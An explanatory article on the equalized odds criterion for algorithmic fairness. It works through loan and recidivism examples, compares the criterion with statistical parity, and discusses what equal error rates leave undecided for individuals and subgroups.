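# Equalized odds: what equal error rates between groups permit for qualified and unqualified individuals

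## What equalized odds requires

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for decisions based on predictions about people, such as a bank's decision to lend to applicants it expects to repay or a court's decision to detain defendants it expects to reoffend. Some predictions are wrong, and the errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex than on another. A decision procedure satisfies equalized odds when qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group, and so do unqualified people. A qualified person here is someone whose true outcome is favourable, such as someone who would repay the loan, succeed in the job or stay out of trouble on release. The decision maker does not know who these people are when making the decision.

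Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion under this name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They meant it to replace statistical parity, which requires every group to have the same acceptance rate. A lender can satisfy statistical parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another. Under equalized odds, the lender compares applicants who would repay only with applicants from other groups who would also repay, and does the same for those who would default.

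### Predictions, outcomes and groups

A predictor is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that uses the available information about a person to guess an outcome. We judge it using three quantities: the true outcome Y, the prediction Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), and the protected attribute A, such as race or sex, that sorts people into groups. In the simplest case, each takes two values. For a loan, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay and Y = 0 that she would default, while Ŷ = 1 means that the bank predicts repayment and makes the loan.

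Every applicant then falls into one of four cells.

| | Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | Rejected (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | True positive | False negative |
| Unqualified (Y = 0) | False positive | True negative |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the bank accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom it turns away. This is one minus the TPR, so requiring equal TPRs is the same as requiring equal false negative rates. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified.

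The TPR and the FPR are both calculated along the rows of the table, so each denominator is everyone with a given true outcome. Dividing down a column gives a different rate, such as the share of accepted people who are unqualified. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by everyone predicted to have it. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) calls that quantity the false discovery rate. A predictor can have equal false positive rates across groups but very unequal false discovery rates, as in the example below.

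### The definition

In the wording of Hardt and colleagues, a predictor satisfies equalized odds with respect to A and Y if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. Put less formally, once one knows a person's true outcome, learning her group gives no further help in guessing what the predictor returned for her. The prediction may still correlate with group membership, but only as far as group membership correlates with the outcome itself. With two groups and two outcomes the definition comes down to a pair of equations:

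Equalized odds requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, both among qualified individuals (Y = 1) and among unqualified individuals (Y = 0). If Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group, this means Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation for y = 1 requires equal TPRs across the two groups, and the equation for y = 0 requires equal FPRs. With more than two groups, both rates must be equal across all of them. The general definition also covers outcomes with many values, but nearly all of the debate concerns binary outcomes.

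These equations don't fix how high or low the rates should be. A perfect predictor satisfies them, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero in every group. A bank that accepts everybody also satisfies them, and so does one that tosses a coin for each applicant, since half of the qualified and half of the unqualified then get loans in every group. Equalized odds therefore serves as a constraint on some other aim. Hardt and colleagues assign a loss to each kind of error and look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the criterion.

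Checking equalized odds also requires reliable records of what people went on to do. Zafar and colleagues recommend their own version of the criterion for settings that have such records. They say that in hiring and lending, biased past human judgments may have corrupted the data.

Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same 2016 paper, keeps only the equation for y = 1. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but there is no condition on those who would default. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, does not involve Y and requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

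Many predictors return a score that estimates how likely the outcome is, and the bank lends to people whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more qualified people and more unqualified people, so the TPR and the FPR rise together. A score satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of group given the true outcome, and any single threshold on such a score produces decisions that also satisfy it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses two looser conditions, on average scores. Members of the positive class must have the same average score in each group ("balance for the positive class"), and so must members of the negative class. When the score can only be 0 or 1, these averages are the TPR and the FPR, so the two conditions together are equivalent to equalized odds.

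In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls a score calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. Calibration therefore compares outcomes among people with the same score, whereas equalized odds compares predictions among people with the same outcome. Some authors also require the score to match the frequency, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. When base rates differ between groups, a predictor that makes mistakes can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds only in special cases.

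### An example with two hundred applicants

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from Group A (A = 0 in the notation above) and 100 from Group B (A = 1). In Group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in Group B, 30 would. The bank's predictor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| – accepted | 48 | 24 |
| – rejected | 12 | 6 |
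| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| – accepted | 4 | 7 |
| – rejected | 36 | 63 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 52% | 31% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. If we know only that an applicant comes from this pool, her chance of acceptance is 83 in 200, or 41.5%. Learning her group changes that estimate to 52% or 31%, depending on the group. If we already know that she would repay, her chance is 80% whichever group she belongs to.

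Statistical parity fails by 21 percentage points. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times the TPR, plus its unqualified share times the FPR. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 for Group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 for Group B. Under equalized odds, the gap between the groups is always the difference in base rates times the difference between the TPR and the FPR, here 0.3 × 0.7. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the TPR equals the FPR, which would make the predictor no better than a lottery. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the chapter *Classification* of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, prove the same incompatibility for scores whenever the outcome has two values.

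Two other figures differ between the groups even though equalized odds holds. The false discovery rate, the share of accepted people who are unqualified, is about 8% in Group A (4 of 52) and about 23% in Group B (7 of 31). The overall share of mistakes also differs, with 16 wrong decisions in Group A and 13 in Group B. Hardt and colleagues write that their criterion enforces that "the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is true among the qualified and among the unqualified, taken separately, but it need not be true of a group as a whole, because the two error rates carry different weights when base rates differ.

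*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives a hypothetical example that fails the criterion. An orange group has 60 loan applicants, 40 of whom would repay, and a blue group has 40, of whom 20 would. The model correctly predicts repayment for 28 of the 40 orange applicants who would repay and 8 of the 20 blue ones, so the true positive rates are 70% and 40%. It wrongly predicts repayment for 8 of the 20 orange applicants who would default and 4 of the 20 blue ones, so the false positive rates are 40% and 20%. The model therefore favors orange applicants whether or not they would repay. Equalized odds would require closing both gaps, while equal opportunity would require closing only the gap in true positive rates.

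### Which error harms whom

In lending, "positive" usually means the favorable outcome, that the applicant would repay. A qualified applicant whom the bank wrongly predicts will default is therefore a false negative. Risk assessment in criminal justice usually reverses the labels, because analysts call "positive" whatever the tool is designed to detect. Y = 1 then means that the defendant would reoffend, Ŷ = 1 means that the tool rates him high risk, and the base rate is the share of a group that would reoffend. The person wronged is then a false positive, a defendant whom the court detains although he would have committed no crime.

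Zafar and colleagues suggest that a pretrial tool might need only equal false positive rates, since it may be more acceptable to release a guilty person than to lock up an innocent one. They suggest that a lender might want equal false negative rates, so that deserving applicants are not disproportionately rejected. Although they equalize different error rates, both recommendations protect the people whose true outcome is favourable. The labels are inconsistent even in the paper that introduced equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of the outcome Y when they set up the problem, but a page later they list not defaulting among the outcomes that Y = 1 stands for.

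The best-known dispute over error rates uses the criminal-justice labels. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high risk. The equivalent complaint in lending is about qualified applicants whom the bank turns away. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. She found that false positive and false negative rates differed between the two groups across the range of possible cut-offs between low and high risk.

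Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give an invented parole example that satisfies equalized odds, with failure as the positive label. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail and 500 succeed. The algorithm predicts failure for 300 of those who fail and 200 of those who succeed. Of 1,500 men, 1,000 fail and 500 succeed, and the algorithm predicts failure for 600 of those who fail and 200 of those who succeed. The true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 40% for both sexes. The people with a grievance are the 200 women and 200 men who would have succeeded on parole but whom the algorithm predicted would fail.

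Swapping the labels does not affect whether equalized odds holds. If the bank in the example had called default the positive outcome, both groups would have a TPR of 90% (the share of defaulters it catches) and an FPR of 20% (the share of good borrowers it mistakes for defaulters). Equal opportunity does depend on the labels, because it constrains only one of the two rates. An analyst who equalizes the TPR of a tool that predicts reoffending protects people who would reoffend from unequal error rates, but not people who wouldn't. Berk and colleagues note that where the outcome is recidivism, equal opportunity concerns those who did not recidivate. When reoffending is the positive label, this requires equal false positive rates.

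### Other names for the criterion

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and equalized odds itself goes by several names. Chouldechova calls equal false positive and false negative rates at a given threshold "error rate balance". Berk and colleagues call it "conditional procedure accuracy equality". Zafar and colleagues, working at the same time as the 2016 authors, write of avoiding "disparate mistreatment". They describe the two notions as equivalent, but their term also covers other measures, including the overall error rate and the false discovery rate. It matches equalized odds only when applied to false positives and false negatives together.

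Barocas and colleagues prefer the term "separation" for equalized odds, because in a diagram of the dependencies the true outcome separates the group from the score. They call statistical parity "independence" and calibration, up to a relabelling of the scores, "sufficiency". Berk and colleagues use "separation" for an unrelated situation, in which perfectly accurate classification is possible. The idea is older than these names. Barocas and colleagues trace related criteria to research on educational and employment testing in the 1960s and 1970s, including a 1978 review by Mary Lewis for the US Federal Aviation Administration that considered equal true and false positive rates as a test of fairness.

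## The case for equalized odds over statistical parity

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to statistical parity. It allows a lender to approve good borrowers from one group and bad ones from another, and a lender who could predict repayment perfectly would usually violate it. They argue that equalized odds avoids both problems and gives lenders a reason to predict repayment better for groups they know little about.

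### Choosing the wrong people at the right rate

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) raises the first objection. In the earlier bank example, each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in Group A and 30 in Group B would repay. Suppose the bank makes 40 loans in each group, lending only to people who would repay in Group A and only to people who would default in Group B. Both acceptance rates are 40%, so statistical parity holds. But the TPR is 67% in Group A (40 of 60) and zero in Group B, where none of the 30 people who would repay gets a loan. The FPR is zero in Group A and 57% in Group B (40 of 70). Statistical parity doesn't detect these differences because it compares acceptance rates without taking into account who would repay.

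Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version of this, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. A lender deliberately picks the wrong members of a group to build a bad track record, then uses that record as a pretext for turning the group away. They admit this would be a senseless way to do business. They also mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in hiring. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

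The same thing can happen without malice. Suppose the bank has years of records on Group A and almost none on Group B. It can identify good borrowers in Group A, but in Group B it does no better than chance. If it still makes 40 loans in each group, on average 12 of the Group B borrowers will repay and 28 will default. The bank then records no defaults in Group A and a 70% default rate in Group B, which makes Group B look like a bad risk even though the bank chose those borrowers at random. Hardt and colleagues say that this pattern "can arise naturally" when there is little or no training data on one group. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls the problem parity's "laziness" and gives the example of a company that selects men carefully and women at random.

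Dwork and colleagues give another example, in which the employer means well. In one group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the other group, the reverse is true. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for talent among finance students will get the weaker members of the first group, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate. If talent is the outcome, this violates equalized odds, because talented members of the first group are less likely to be hired than talented members of the second.

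### Ruling out the perfect predictor

The second objection is that statistical parity can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 60 people in Group A and 30 in Group B, which violates statistical parity by 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues write that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches what actually happens.

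The table compares four ways in which the bank might lend.

| Who gets loans | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Acceptance rate (A, B) | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 qualified; B: 40 unqualified | 67%, 0% | 0%, 57% | 40%, 40% | Holds | Fails |
| A: 40 qualified; B: 12 qualified and 28 unqualified | 67%, 40% | 0%, 40% | 40%, 40% | Holds | Fails |
| A: 40 qualified; B: 20 qualified | 67%, 67% | 0%, 0% | 40%, 20% | Fails | Holds |
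| Everyone who would repay, and nobody else | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 60%, 30% | Fails | Holds |

To satisfy parity, a bank with perfect foresight would have to make mistakes on purpose. If it made 45 loans in each group, it would turn away 15 good borrowers in Group A and lend to 15 future defaulters in Group B. If it made 30 in each, it would turn away 30 good borrowers in Group A. Any choice that satisfies parity leads to at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. In *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, Ramnarayan (2018) argues that parity may be fair to groups but is "blatantly unfair" to the unlucky individuals whom the classifier singles out for random treatment.

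The objection also applies to predictors that are very good but not perfect. Suppose the bank's TPR is at least 95% and its FPR at most 5% in both groups. Neither rate can then differ between the groups by more than five points, so equalized odds nearly holds. The acceptance rate, however, must be at least 57% in Group A and at most 33.5% in Group B. Better prediction therefore brings the bank closer to equalized odds but, when base rates differ this much, keeps it far from parity. In a study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues also found that parity reduced a lender's profit more than equalized odds did.

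### Who pays for uncertainty

Equalized odds also penalizes a predictor that works well only for the majority. Suppose a lender has 900 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants, and half of each group would repay. Its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10% for the majority. It has no useful information about the minority applicants and decides each case by coin toss, so both rates are 50% for them. It gets 860 of the 1,000 decisions right. If it studied the minority applicants and reached a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, it would get 890 right. A lender who cares only about total accuracy might decide that 30 more correct decisions were not worth the expense.

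Under equalized odds, the lender cannot do better than chance for the minority, so it can equalize the rates only by deciding at random for everyone, and it gets about 500 decisions right. If it studies the minority applicants and reaches the same 80% and 20% rates, it can use them for both groups and get 800 right. The research then adds 300 correct decisions instead of 30.

Equalized odds gives lenders an incentive to predict repayment well in every group. Hardt and colleagues show that the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits how well an equalized-odds predictor can perform, and that the performance lost by neglecting a small group is not proportional to the group's size. Without this constraint, they note, a lender that maximizes profit may find that a small group isn't worth the effort of understanding, and its qualified members then go without loans. Equalized odds moves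 the burden of uncertainty from the group to the lender, which Hardt and colleagues think is reasonable because the lender can invest in better data and models, while the applicants cannot. They also expect lenders to look for information that bears directly on repayment, since using group membership as a stand-in for it won't help them meet the criterion.

Equal opportunity creates a weaker incentive of the same kind. A lender that cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones in a small group must accept more of both to raise the group's true positive rate to the common level. The lender loses money on the extra defaults, but the loss is roughly proportional to the group's size, and the lender can keep using its better information about the majority.

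Fu, Aseri and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about investment in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*. They compare rules such as equal opportunity with current law, which bars firms from using demographic information in their decisions. They show that the newer rules limit what a firm gains from a more accurate algorithm. Profit-maximizing firms could then underinvest in accuracy and leave everyone worse off, including the group the rules are meant to protect.

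The lending example suggests how both arguments could be right. Once the lender has reached a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for the minority, it would gain nothing under equalized odds by raising its majority TPR to 95% and cutting its majority FPR to 5%. Without the constraint, the lender would make 45 more correct decisions. Equalized odds raises the return on research into the worst-predicted group and can remove the return on research into the others. Whether firms invest more overall depends on what each kind of research costs. The incentive argument also assumes that unequal error rates reflect poor information about a group, which critics of equalized odds dispute.

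### How much equalized odds narrows the gap

Equalized odds brings acceptance rates closer together than the base rates are, though it doesn't require them to be equal. In the original bank example, a 30-point gap in base rates became a 21-point gap in acceptance rates. In *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, McNamara (2019) proves that equalized odds always narrows the gap when the base rates differ and the predictor makes some mistakes but does better than chance.

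In McNamara's proof, the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by α, the TPR minus the FPR. If α were 1, the predictions would reproduce the whole difference in base rates. A predictor that beats chance but makes some mistakes has an α between 0 and 1, so the gap in predictions is smaller than the gap in base rates but doesn't disappear. McNamara calls this "partially equalized outcomes".

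Conversely, an imperfect predictor that reproduces the full difference in base rates must violate equalized odds. McNamara illustrates this with ProPublica's data on reoffending in Broward County. He trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 70% of the 7,214 records and tested it on the rest. The positive outcome is reoffending, and the figures are average predicted probabilities.

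| | African-American | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffending rate | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| Average predicted risk | 55.2% | 40.7% |
| Average predicted risk among non-reoffenders | 47.8% | 36.2% |
| Average predicted risk among reoffenders | 61.5% | 47.4% |

The model predicted the overall reoffending rate in each group about correctly. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was more than 11 points higher for African-American defendants than for others. McNamara attributes this to stereotyping. The model uses trends across groups to make predictions about individuals, which disadvantages people who are unusual for their group, such as non-reoffenders from a group with a high reoffending rate.

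Equalized odds would have changed these predictions a great deal. Across all defendants, the average predicted risk was 55.7% for reoffenders and 41.4% for non-reoffenders, so α is only about 0.14. If the model had satisfied equalized odds with those averages, the 14-point difference in reoffending between the groups would have become a difference of about 2 points in predicted risk. Under equalized odds, the groups' average predictions can differ substantially only if the model predicts well, so for a weak predictor the criterion comes close to requiring statistical parity.

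The second objection to parity is less decisive than it first appears, because equalized odds allows only a perfect predictor to reflect the full difference between groups. Hardt and colleagues accept this and say that their criterion amounts to a kind of affirmative action in some situations. They defend the adjustment by arguing that uncertainty can make a score more strongly correlated with group membership than the outcome is.

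McNamara also considers what happens if the error rates are only roughly equal. If the bank's TPR and FPR in each group may differ by up to 5% from their overall values of 80% and 10%, the TPRs must lie between 76% and 84% and the FPRs between 9.5% and 10.5%. By his formula, the gap in acceptance rates is then between about 17 and 25 points. Statistical parity is impossible in this example unless the permitted deviation is at least 25%.

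### Why a useful predictor can rarely satisfy both

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use a graph to show why only a lottery satisfies both criteria when base rates differ. The graph has the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. If p is a group's base rate and q its acceptance rate, then

TPR = q/p − ((1 − p)/p) × FPR.

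For a fixed acceptance rate, this is a downward-sloping line. A lender can move along the line without changing the number of loans in a group by replacing unqualified borrowers with qualified ones. The slope depends on the base rate, so groups with different base rates have different lines.

At an acceptance rate of 40%, Group A's line starts at a TPR of 67% and an FPR of zero, the bank's rates when it chose only good borrowers. Group B's line reaches a TPR of zero at an FPR of 57%, the bank's rates when it chose only bad ones. The lines cross only where the TPR and the FPR are both 40%. There, the bank accepts applicants who would repay and applicants who wouldn't at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

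Bargh and colleagues invent an example in which a bank uses a predictor to decide which mortgage applications to examine further. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would.

| | TPR (experienced, young) | FPR (experienced, young) | Selection rate (experienced, young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
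| Equalized odds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Parity with equal TPRs | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity with equal FPRs | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

The predictor in the third row is better than chance and satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity, the weaker criterion. However, young workers who would not repay are more than twice as likely to be selected as experienced workers who would not. In the last row, qualified experienced workers have a 45% chance of selection, compared with 80% for qualified young workers. A bank that insists on parity has to decide which of these inequalities it will accept.

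### When the outcomes are missing or unreliable

Checking statistical parity doesn't require knowing who was qualified. This is a practical advantage because, as Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security point out, reliable records of true outcomes are often unavailable. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends checking whether each group's share of the people a profiling system selects matches its share of the population, a test that Bargh and colleagues prove is equivalent to statistical parity.

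They also warn that a system may pass the test with very unequal error rates, or fail it when the error rates are equal but the base rates differ. They recommend that auditors look for a difference in base rates before drawing conclusions, even if they can only estimate it.

*Machine learning fairness notions* also recommends parity when outcomes are recorded but flawed or biased measurement makes the records untrustworthy. McNamara gives the example of existing risk assessments that lead the authorities to single out particular populations, which can distort recorded trends in reoffending. A predictor that matched such records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but reproduce the distortion. Ramnarayan argues that even when records are accurate, current base rates may not be the best guide to whom a bank should accept if past mistreatment explains why one group repays less often. In that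 case, he says, parity might be fairer. He still prefers to build the effects of past injustice into other criteria, because a classifier that must satisfy parity without enough information can treat individuals unfairly.

The case for equalized odds over statistical parity is strongest when the recorded outcome is accurate and a fair basis for the decision. The recorded outcome may be accurate more often in lending than in hiring, because a bank can observe whether its borrowers repay, while a hiring record may contain only managers' past judgments. But the bank doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

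Hardt and colleagues advise users of equalized odds to choose reliable outcome variables, and warn that the measurement of an outcome may be biased. Their test uses only the outcomes, predictions and group labels, not what information went into a prediction or why it was relevant. They therefore say that meeting the criterion does not conclusively prove fairness, and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They offer it as a way to find and measure possible problems, which people who know the field must then investigate.

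## What equal error rates leave undecided for each person

Equalized odds stops a lender from accepting good borrowers in one group and bad ones in another, but only by comparing group averages. Once those averages match, the criterion doesn't restrict which qualified or unqualified applicants get loans. The objection to parity still applies in a narrower form, since a lender may treat some qualified people very badly as long as it does so at the same rate in every group.

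### Two equations for two hundred applicants

In the original bank example, each group has 100 applicants, the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 10%. An applicant's probability p of getting a loan is either 0 or 1 if the bank's rule always gives the same answer to the same application, and can lie in between if the bank sometimes draws lots. A group's TPR is the average of p over its qualified members, and its FPR is the average over its unqualified members. Equalized odds requires each average to match across the two groups. This puts two equations on the 200 probabilities that the bank's rule sets, and equal opportunity keeps only the one for TPR.

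Suppose two Group A applicants would both repay, but only one gets a loan. If the bank swaps their decisions, Group A's TPR stays at 80%, because it depends only on how many qualified members get loans. The other rates don't change either, because neither person counts toward them. The bank can make any number of swaps between people in the same group with the same true outcome, and equalized odds will still hold.

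The bank rejects 12 of the 60 qualified applicants in Group A and 6 of the 30 in Group B. It accepts 4 of the 40 unqualified applicants in Group A and 7 of the 70 in Group B. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, the number of different lists of borrowers with these counts is

C(60, 12) × C(30, 6) × C(40, 4) × C(70, 7) ≈ 9 × 10³¹.

Every list has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. The bank can't choose freely among them because it doesn't know who would repay. Its data and model determine which list it ends up with. A model that relies mainly on income and one that relies mainly on payment history could have identical error rates and still reject different people.

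A TPR of 80% means that the bank approves 80% of qualified applicants, but their individual chances of a loan can differ. For an observer who knows only that an applicant is qualified, 80% is the right estimate of that applicant's chance. But if the bank rejects everyone from a certain postcode, a qualified applicant who lives there has no chance of a loan, while one across the street may be certain to get one. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, trace the problem to the word "rate", which means an average over a population.

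*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) summarises a workshop of about fifty experts. It concludes that statistical fairness criteria, including equalized odds, offer guarantees to "average" members of protected groups but, on their own, nothing meaningful to individuals or to smaller groups within the protected ones.

### Who the rejected applicants might be

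All 90 qualified applicants would repay, some easily and others barely. The 18 whom the bank rejects might be the ones who would barely repay. Few people would call this unfair, because these applicants look most like future defaulters and even a careful lender would make mistakes about them.

The 18 might instead be the strongest applicants in the pool. This could happen if the bank rejected anyone without a credit record and the most financially secure applicants had never needed to borrow. Or, if the bank somehow knew who would repay, it might draw lots among them. Each of them would then face the same 20% risk of rejection, and the TPR would equal every qualified person's chance of approval.

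The 18 rejected qualified applicants might also all live in one neighbourhood. Suppose 12 of Group A's qualified applicants and 6 of Group B's live there, and the bank rejects every application from the area but accepts all other qualified applicants. For both groups, the TPR is then zero inside the neighbourhood and 100% outside it. Each group's overall TPR is still 80%, because a fifth of its qualified applicants live in the neighbourhood.

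Equalized odds also doesn't determine which 11 unqualified people get loans. They might be nearly qualified people who would fall behind in the final months, or the least qualified, who would never make a payment. In the worst case, the bank refuses the 18 strongest applicants and lends to the 11 weakest, and still satisfies equalized odds exactly.

The bank's mistakes can also be worse in one group than in the other. In Group A, it might misjudge only borderline cases. In Group B, it might reject the six best applicants and lend to the seven people who would leave the largest unpaid debts. This most closely resembles the original complaint about parity.

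Equalized odds also permits part of the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues describe, in which a lender builds a bad record for a group on purpose. The bank can't approve more defaulters in Group B without raising the group's FPR, but it can choose defaulters who will leave more unpaid, which doesn't change the error rates. If each of the seven defaulters leaves $10,000 unpaid, the bank loses about $2,260 per loan in Group B. If each leaves $1,000 unpaid, it loses about $226.

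Dwork and colleagues also describe "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one outstanding applicant from outside the protected group so that it can point to her when a member of the protected group complains of discrimination. Equalized odds doesn't prevent this either, because the bank already rejects 12 qualified people in Group A and can make sure the best applicant is one of them.

### How badly a subgroup can fare

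A group's TPR places some limit on how badly the bank can treat part of the group. Suppose a subgroup contains a share s of the group's qualified members. In the worst case, everyone wrongly rejected belongs to the subgroup, and its own TPR is (s − (1 − TPR)) / s, or zero if that is negative.

| Subgroup's share of the group's qualified members | Lowest possible TPR in the subgroup if the group's TPR is 80% | Lowest possible TPR in the subgroup if the group's TPR is 95% |
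|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 94% |

Small subgroups have the least protection. When the true positive rate is 80%, the bank can reject every qualified member of any subgroup that makes up a fifth or less of the group's qualified people.

In the best-known illustration of this problem, Kearns and colleagues imagine a society divided equally into men and women, and into a blue and a green race. A court jails everyone in two large subgroups, blue men and green women, and releases everyone else. If the people who would not reoffend are spread evenly across the four combinations, the false positive rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people. Kearns and colleagues write that equal rates are "cold comfort" to any individual blue man or green woman.

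In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give an earlier version with black and white men and women. They assume the true outcome is unrelated to race or sex, so the true positive rates are also 50% for each race and each sex. Full equalized odds therefore holds for race and for sex separately.

These examples depend on a very inaccurate rule. Blue men are half of all men, so the court can jail every innocent blue man only if the false positive rate among men is at least 50%. If the rate were 10%, the court could jail at most 20% of innocent blue men. That would still be a serious inequality, since innocent green men would face no risk, but a much smaller one than the example suggests. Kearns, Neel and colleagues report that standard learning methods, applied to real data, produced similar but less extreme violations for subgroups.

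### Rules that nobody would want

Equalized odds doesn't set the level of the rates, so some very bad rules satisfy it. The table compares the bank's original rule with three others that also satisfy equalized odds. The lottery's figures are averages.

| Rule | TPR in both groups | FPR in both groups | Loans (A, B) | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 80% | 10% | 52, 31 | 171 |
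| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 0, 0 | 110 |
| Same lottery for everyone | 30% | 30% | 30, 30 | 104 |
| Favour the unqualified | 10% | 80% | 38, 59 | 31 |

Under the last rule, 6 of the 60 people in Group A who would repay get loans, as do 3 of the 30 in Group B. Among those who would default, 32 of 40 in Group A and 56 of 70 in Group B get loans. In both groups, a qualified person is one-eighth as likely to get a loan as an unqualified one.

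Hardt and colleagues dismiss such rules as worse than guessing, and so undesirable under any reasonable measure of loss. An ordinary lender would never choose a rule that favours defaulters, but only because it wants to be repaid. A lender that earned more from late fees and seized collateral than from borrowers who paid on time might prefer the last rule in the table, and equalized odds would allow it as long as the lender exploited both groups at the same rate.

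*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls a rule fair within a group if everyone it accepts has a higher probability of the good outcome than everyone it rejects. In the most extreme violation, everyone accepted has a lower probability than everyone rejected. If the probabilities are accurate, such a rule can't accept qualified people at a higher rate than unqualified ones. It could have a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 80%, but not the original 80% and 10%. Good error rates therefore rule out a complete reversal, but they still allow the bank to reject some of its best applicants.

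The two blanket rules are weaker evidence against equalized odds than the rule that favours the unqualified, which gives loans to people who would default and refuses people who would repay. Rejecting everyone is useless as a lending policy, but no applicant does better than another. Treating everyone alike can even be the right policy. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses need lead paint removed. Because missing a contaminated house could poison children and removal is comparatively cheap, the city's system recommends it for every house, which Fleisher considers perfectly fair.

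### Why the objection is weaker than it was against parity

Under parity, the bank could reject all 30 qualified people in Group B while accepting only qualified people in Group A. Under equalized odds, rejecting all 30 would also require rejecting all 60 qualified people in Group A. If the bank rejects a larger share of qualified people in one group, it must reject the same share in the other and lose good customers there too.

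Equalized odds also makes careless selection in one group much harder to hide. Fleisher describes a college admissions system that is accurate for white applicants but picks Black applicants at random. Such a system can easily satisfy parity. To use the case against equal false positive rates, Fleisher has to suppose that the random picks happen to produce equal rates by luck. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defines the criteria in terms of expected rates so that luck makes no difference. On that definition, using a lottery for one group and a useful predictor for the other always violates equalized odds, because the lottery's expected TPR equals its expected FPR and the predictor's does not.

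The number of people whom the bank can mistreat also falls as its decisions become more accurate. It rejects 18 qualified applicants at a TPR of 80% and 9 at a TPR of 90%. If the TPR is 100% and the FPR is zero, only one list of borrowers is possible. Under parity, the bank could still choose badly in one group even if it knew exactly who was qualified.

But better information alone doesn't protect anyone. A bank with perfect foresight could still keep its TPR at 80% in both groups and choose which 18 people to refuse. Applicants are safe only if the bank uses what it knows to decide accurately, which equalized odds encourages but doesn't require.

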